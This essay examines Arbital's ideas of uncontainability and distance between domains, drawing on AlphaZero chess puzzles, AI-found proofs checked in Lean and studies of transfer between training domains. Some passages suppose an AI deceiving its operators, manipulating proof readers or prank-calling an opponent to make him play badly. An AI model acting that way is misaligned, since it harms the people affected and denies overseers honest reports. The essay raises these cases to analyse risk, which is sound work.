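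| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. No comparison group practised on other hard puzzles, so the study cannot rule this out.

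In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour matters because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

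Schut and colleagues do not use Arbital's terms, so applying them here requires interpretation. AlphaZero seems to be uncontainable in chess even for world champions, who missed three quarters of its ideas at first. The evidence is against strong uncontainability for the ideas in the study, since the grandmasters could follow the solutions and called some of them "clever". But they saw AlphaZero's planned continuations as well as its moves. A player who saw only the bishop's detour might well have thought it a waste of time, so the result of Arbital's test depends on how much of a strategy people are shown.

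The study also provides little information about the ideas that its filters removed. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* that the early layers of another grandmaster-level network encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but deeper layers did so with 50% to 65% accuracy. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people would find hard to learn, although people may still be able to learn ideas that match existing human concepts poorly.

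### Proofs that people can check

Mathematics provides a harder test, because AI systems now prove theorems that human experts had failed to prove for years. One is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials that take n bits as input and always have a value between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies by a reasonable amount, at least one bit has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), however many bits there are.

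The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02, and that of x₃ is 0.01.

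The conjecture matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can estimate this chance by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. The conjecture therefore implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

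In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which it had found with a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August read the proof and wrote an exposition for other experts. They said that the proof brought several known lines of work together "in a rather magical way". Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), but he believed it because Lean had accepted it and the experts had read it.

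This looks like ordinary uncontainability in Arbital's terms, which neither PSI nor Aaronson uses. The experts had not found the proof, but they could follow it when they saw it, and it built on ideas they knew.

Other recent proofs are much harder to follow. The day after OpenAI released hundreds of results, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called a construction in one of them "alien craziness". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge did not publish a paper explaining the proof, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

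The proof was nevertheless certified as correct within a day by the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Volunteers compiled the code, confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran several independent proof checkers on the result. They said they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas.

With the Riemann proof, someone can recognise that a strategy works without understanding why, whereas in the air-conditioner example the two go together. A mathematician with a checker can be confident that the 17-million-line proof is valid even if they follow none of its ideas, but they could not tell with only a pencil. If we allow the observer to use a checker, formal mathematics leaves little room for strong uncontainability, because anyone can test a finished proof without learning the facts behind it. Without a checker,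 the Riemann proof comes close to Yudkowsky's description of a strategy that we wouldn't understand even if we glimpsed it.

To predict Deep Blue's move by hand, a person has to repeat its search, but a proof checker only has to follow the steps of the proof that an AI has found. Checking the proof doesn't help anyone foresee what the AI will prove next or how.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The statement in the code is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

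Some critics want more from a proof than a guarantee that the theorem is true. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof and learn from it. These are good reasons to want explanations, but they don't weaken the evidence that the theorems are true.

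Few domains outside mathematics have anything like a proof checker. The only way to convince an 11th-century sceptic that an air conditioner works, without teaching them physics, would be to switch it on. Testing a dangerous plan by carrying it out would reveal the danger too late. Even checking a proof is safe only if the checking stays narrow. The volunteers who verified the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an inert export so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Compiling AI-written code is riskier, because the code could in theory delete files on the computer that runs it.

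## How far apart domains are, and what makes an AI general

An AI that can only write proofs is easier to guard against than one that can also manipulate the people who read them. This is less reassuring if the first AI would have to learn little to become the second. Arbital's page on distances between domains is about how far competence in one domain can be separated from competence in another. The distance between two domains is how much someone must add to an agent competent in the first to make it competent in the second.

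The page calls X and Y separate domains if an agent could learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. Arithmetic and accountancy are separate because a child can learn arithmetic without knowing any accountancy, even though nobody can learn accountancy without arithmetic. A designer who knows only that two abilities are separate therefore doesn't know which one can exist without the other.

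A fuller definition of a domain as a "compact unit of knowledge" takes account of what the agent already knows. Let Z be a set of domains, and let W be the background algorithms and knowledge that the agent can use in any of them. A domain X is distinct within Z, relative to W, if an agent that has W can reason well about X using ideas that mostly relate to each other and are not tangled up with the other domains in Z.

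Whether a domain is distinct can depend on the choice of W. Suppose Z contains chess, Go and draughts, and W includes the ability to search ahead through possible moves. What remains to learn about chess, such as openings and pawn structures, has little to do with the other two games, so chess is distinct. If W does not include search, much of what a player needs to learn for chess is also useful in draughts, so chess is less distinct.

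### Blue cars and red cars

Arbital uses blue cars and red cars as an easy example of domains that are close together. The simplest way to predict or control a blue car nearly always works for a red one too. For most natural designs, an engineer would have to change almost nothing in an agent that reasons well about blue cars to make it handle red ones, so the design distance is tiny. The agent would also need little or no extra learning.

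The two measures give different results if somebody adds a component that stops the agent from reasoning about red cars. The design distance grows because someone would have to find and remove the component, but the agent still has almost all the knowledge it needs. If the component fails, the agent can immediately reason about red cars. Arbital makes this point against an imaginary proposal to build an AI that knows how to do good things but not bad things.

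AlphaZero is the reverse case. Its designers had to change very little for the same learning algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But a copy trained on chess has to learn Go from scratch.

### Three disputed pairs

Researchers are more likely to disagree about Arbital's other examples, all of which assume straightforward designs:

- Is an AI that is good at designing cars also close to learning how to design aeroplanes?
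- Would the first general AI with superhuman ability to design cars, including their software, be at least par-human at inventing mathematical proofs?
- Does such an AI have to think about most of the facts and ideas it would need to understand and manipulate people?

The first pair is about future learning, the second about abilities the AI already has, and the third about knowledge it needs. An AI could be quick to learn about people and still know little about them now.

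Arbital calls these distances theory-laden because nobody can judge them just by looking at the objects. Cars and aeroplanes look different, but the distance between designing one and designing the other depends on whether engineering is mostly a general skill of modelling and testing designs or mostly knowledge of particular machines. An ancient Greek would have thought that captaining a ship and forging an anvil were quite different kinds of work, but someone who knows about the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, might notice that both involve correcting errors in real time.

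Arbital concludes that we probably overestimate the distances between domains, because we see the surface differences but not the underlying mental work. This correction is reasonable on average, but we can't use it to determine how far apart two particular domains are. Some people seriously but wrongly predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI.

### Learning many domains and planning across them

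Arbital describes general intelligence as the ability to learn a wide variety of domains and to plan within and across them. A bee is born able to build hives and a beaver is born with an instinct for dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam with a honeycomb structure. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, but humans learn far more domains that evolution did not build into them, and general intelligence is whatever makes this possible.

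AlphaGo could not plan across domains. It considered only legal Go moves as ways to win, so it could not have made a prank call to its opponent, Lee Sedol, the night before a game to make him play badly. A general AI might learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when they are tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It would need all of these facts to form the plan. For example, an AI that understood phones but not sleep would have no reason to call.

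Humans are the only known example of such broad learning, but Arbital distinguishes general AI from human-level AI because people also have specialised abilities that evolved for other reasons, such as throwing stones and outwitting rivals. A mind without these might be weaker than ours overall and still be able to learn a huge variety of domains. AlphaGo, by contrast, had superhuman ability in one domain and no generality.

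People who give general intelligence a central role expect many domains to be close together. Arbital's page on distances describes their view that only a "weird or twisted design" would produce a superhuman car designer that could not be adapted to prove theorems with minor changes. On this view, humans outdo chimpanzees at so many things because the same underlying problems keep coming up.

Others are more impressed that superhuman chess programs cannot play Go and that AlphaGo cannot drive. They suspect that humans use general intelligence for everything because it is the only tool we have. If so, the natural design for a superhuman engineer might be a specialised one that is far from being able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

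AlphaZero complicates this second argument, since one algorithm learned several games. Language models complicate it further, since they write software and one was responsible for the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. But their developers train them on both code and mathematics, so having both abilities does not show that either one led to the other.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

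Researchers can get closer to measuring the distance between domains by training a language model in one domain and testing it in others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models and then ran a controlled experiment. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, which had not yet had this kind of specialised training, and trained copies of it on 47,000 maths problems. Some copies learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. Another used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each problem many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers.

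The team tested the copies on maths, on other reasoning tasks (science, medicine, coding and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

| Tests | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

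Each figure is the average score on four tests. The paper gives 60.0 for other reasoning after reinforcement learning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

Both methods improved maths scores by a similar amount, but imitation more than halved the scores on tasks that need little reasoning. In the wider comparison, all nine models trained by imitation got worse at these tasks, while four of the five trained by reinforcement learning got better. How far maths is from conversation therefore depends on the learner as well as on the two subjects, as Arbital's definition allows.

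Huan and colleagues also propose a number for transfer. They divide each test's gain by its original score, average these relative gains within a group to get ΔR, and compute

TI = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(maths).

A positive index means that the other tests improved along with maths. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored +79.6 for other reasoning and +29.3 for tasks that need little reasoning. The raw scores are a better guide, because the index is easily distorted. In both groups, nearly nine-tenths of the relative gain comes from a single test on which the original model scored only about 10%. One imitation-trained copy scored +741.5 for other reasoning because it had improved so little at maths.

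Reinforcement learning does not guarantee transfer either. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained this way on maths had, after 100 steps, gained 1.74 points within that domain and lost 0.31 outside it, and the gap widened with further training.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from each of four domains in turn. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the improvement in percentage points on each test.

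| Trained on | Maths | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, but maths training did little for the puzzles. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a great deal of maths in pretraining, so almost any practice at reasoning helped it use what it had learned. In Arbital's terms, much of maths would already have been in the background W.

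Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. The model began at about 10% on the science test, which is worse than guessing among four options, so it probably also learned to give its answers in the required form. Starting scores also vary between studies. The model started at around 40% on the maths test here, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.6% for the same model and test.

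Yin and colleagues compared training on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, with training on everyday chat requests, where a second model scored the replies for quality. Chat training raised the maths score to 79.2%, almost the same as the 79.8% from maths training. Both also raised a coding score from 58.5% to about 82%, although the maths problems included almost no programming. Chat training helped more on a test of open-ended conversation, raising the score from 4.3% to 61.2%, while maths training raised it to 29.9%. This suggests that it may be hard to keep a conversational AI ignorant of technical subjects, at least if it has already read about them.

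### Good engineers that are bad at modelling people

One position Arbital lists as seriously held is that an AI could, at a given moment, be a superhumanly good engineer without being very good at modelling human psychology. Such an AI would be valuable because it could design machines but would struggle to deceive its operators. This limitation might not last if the AI is general, because it could learn about people later, and human psychology is a rich domain in which its operators might not notice what it had found.

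Models trained to reason at length about maths and code offer some evidence. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, gave nine models three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. On ToMATO, a test based on conversations, every reasoning model scored lower than its ordinary counterpart. Qwen3-8B, for example, got 70.5% with reasoning off and 64.8% with it on. The reasoning versions did better on a second test. Results were mixed on the third, which involves beliefs about other people's beliefs, and on which OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest.

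de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models coped better when the researchers changed the wording or details of a story. They attribute this to a more reliable search for the right answer, and doubt that the models had acquired new ways of thinking about minds. The two studies are compatible. Getting better at technical reasoning does not automatically make a model much better at understanding people, so the domains are at least partly separate.

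But all of these models show some understanding of people. Even the weakest scored close to 65% on ToMATO, because language models are trained on text full of human beliefs and motives. An engineer who wanted an AI with little understanding of people would probably have to start by choosing different training data.

### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

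Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first sum accounts for about half of the variance and gives every benchmark listed a positive weight. The second accounts for much less, and is high for models that operate computers well but do worse at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised this pattern as that of Anthropic's Claude models.

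Two kinds of world could produce this pattern. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the tasks, so improving it improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers pay for all of them. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and its Claude models were not exceptional at advanced maths, which Epoch AI considers slight evidence for the contingent world. An Anthropic model has since helped to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but this doesn't show which world we are in, because the company may have worked on maths separately.

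Correlated scores are therefore weak evidence that domains are close. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power and more data of every kind, which can raise scores in many domains at once. The correlations are still useful for predicting how a new model will do on a test before anyone runs it. To find out whether improving one ability improves another, researchers have to change the training in one domain and hold the rest fixed, as the transfer experiments do.

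The word "general" adds to the confusion. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. Arbital's discussion is about what separates humans from chimpanzees, which differences among humans may not reveal. Arbital's analogy is that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, not whether a single "Fly-Q" score predicts which pigeons are fastest.

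### Dividing ability by faculty

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes to measure generality across ten cognitive faculties rather than a list of subjects. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The paper includes law and medicine only as kinds of knowledge within memory, and spreads coding over several faculties, including perception (understanding code) and generation (writing it).

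Testers would give an AI private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the AI outperforms on each faculty. The team says several faculties, including metacognition and learning, still lack good tests.

In *Are there cognitive realms?*, the blogger tsvibt (2022) similarly distinguishes a domain, which is a type of task or environment, from a "realm", which is a type of thinking. One type of thinking can be useful in many domains, and one domain can call for several types of thinking, so a list of domains can't replace a list of realms, or the reverse.

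A profile of faculties could explain failures that look unrelated when we sort them by subject. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests that AI models perform unevenly because they lack abilities such as metacognition. For example, a model that keeps producing impossible chess positions could write a program to check them if it detected its errors. The same failure to detect errors might spoil a legal brief or a lab protocol, but separate grades in chess, law and biology would not reveal the common cause.

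Grades by domain also show things that the profile misses. An AI with excellent reasoning and memory might know too little chemistry to be dangerous, or more than enough. Burnell and colleagues say that their tests cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do. The comparison group is also a problem at the top of the scale, because very few people in a representative sample are grandmasters or research mathematicians. An AI in the 99th percentile could be anywhere from very good to strongly superhuman.

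### Whether humans are general

Both approaches treat people as the model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. Evolution made humans good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and we feel general because we cannot see what we are unable to do. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. He is good at chess compared with other people, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

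Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

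This is true, but it doesn't count against Arbital's definition, which requires only that humans learn far more widely than chimpanzees. Arbital agrees that we are not perfectly general, since we learn to walk more easily than we learn calculus, even though calculus is objectively simpler. It also warns against concluding that human generality is unremarkable just because no mind can solve every problem.

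Goldfeder and colleagues make the more serious claim that, with limited resources, an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry will probably not beat a specialist at either. Their best example is AlphaFold, which made great progress in predicting protein shapes by concentrating on that task. But shared training can also help. Maths practice has improved coding, and general language models have overtaken many specialised language programs. Which effect is larger depends on how much the tasks have in common, so the argument for specialists rests on an assumption about how far apart the tasks are.

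Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to measure how quickly an AI learns new skills instead of checking off the ones it has. This comes close to measuring domain distance directly, and it would identify an AI that knows little about people today but could understand them by next week. Grading each domain or profiling the AI's faculties might miss that, although DeepMind's framework does include learning among its ten faculties. Testers would still have to choose which new tasks to set, and an AI that learned ten games in an afternoon might take much longer to learn psychology.
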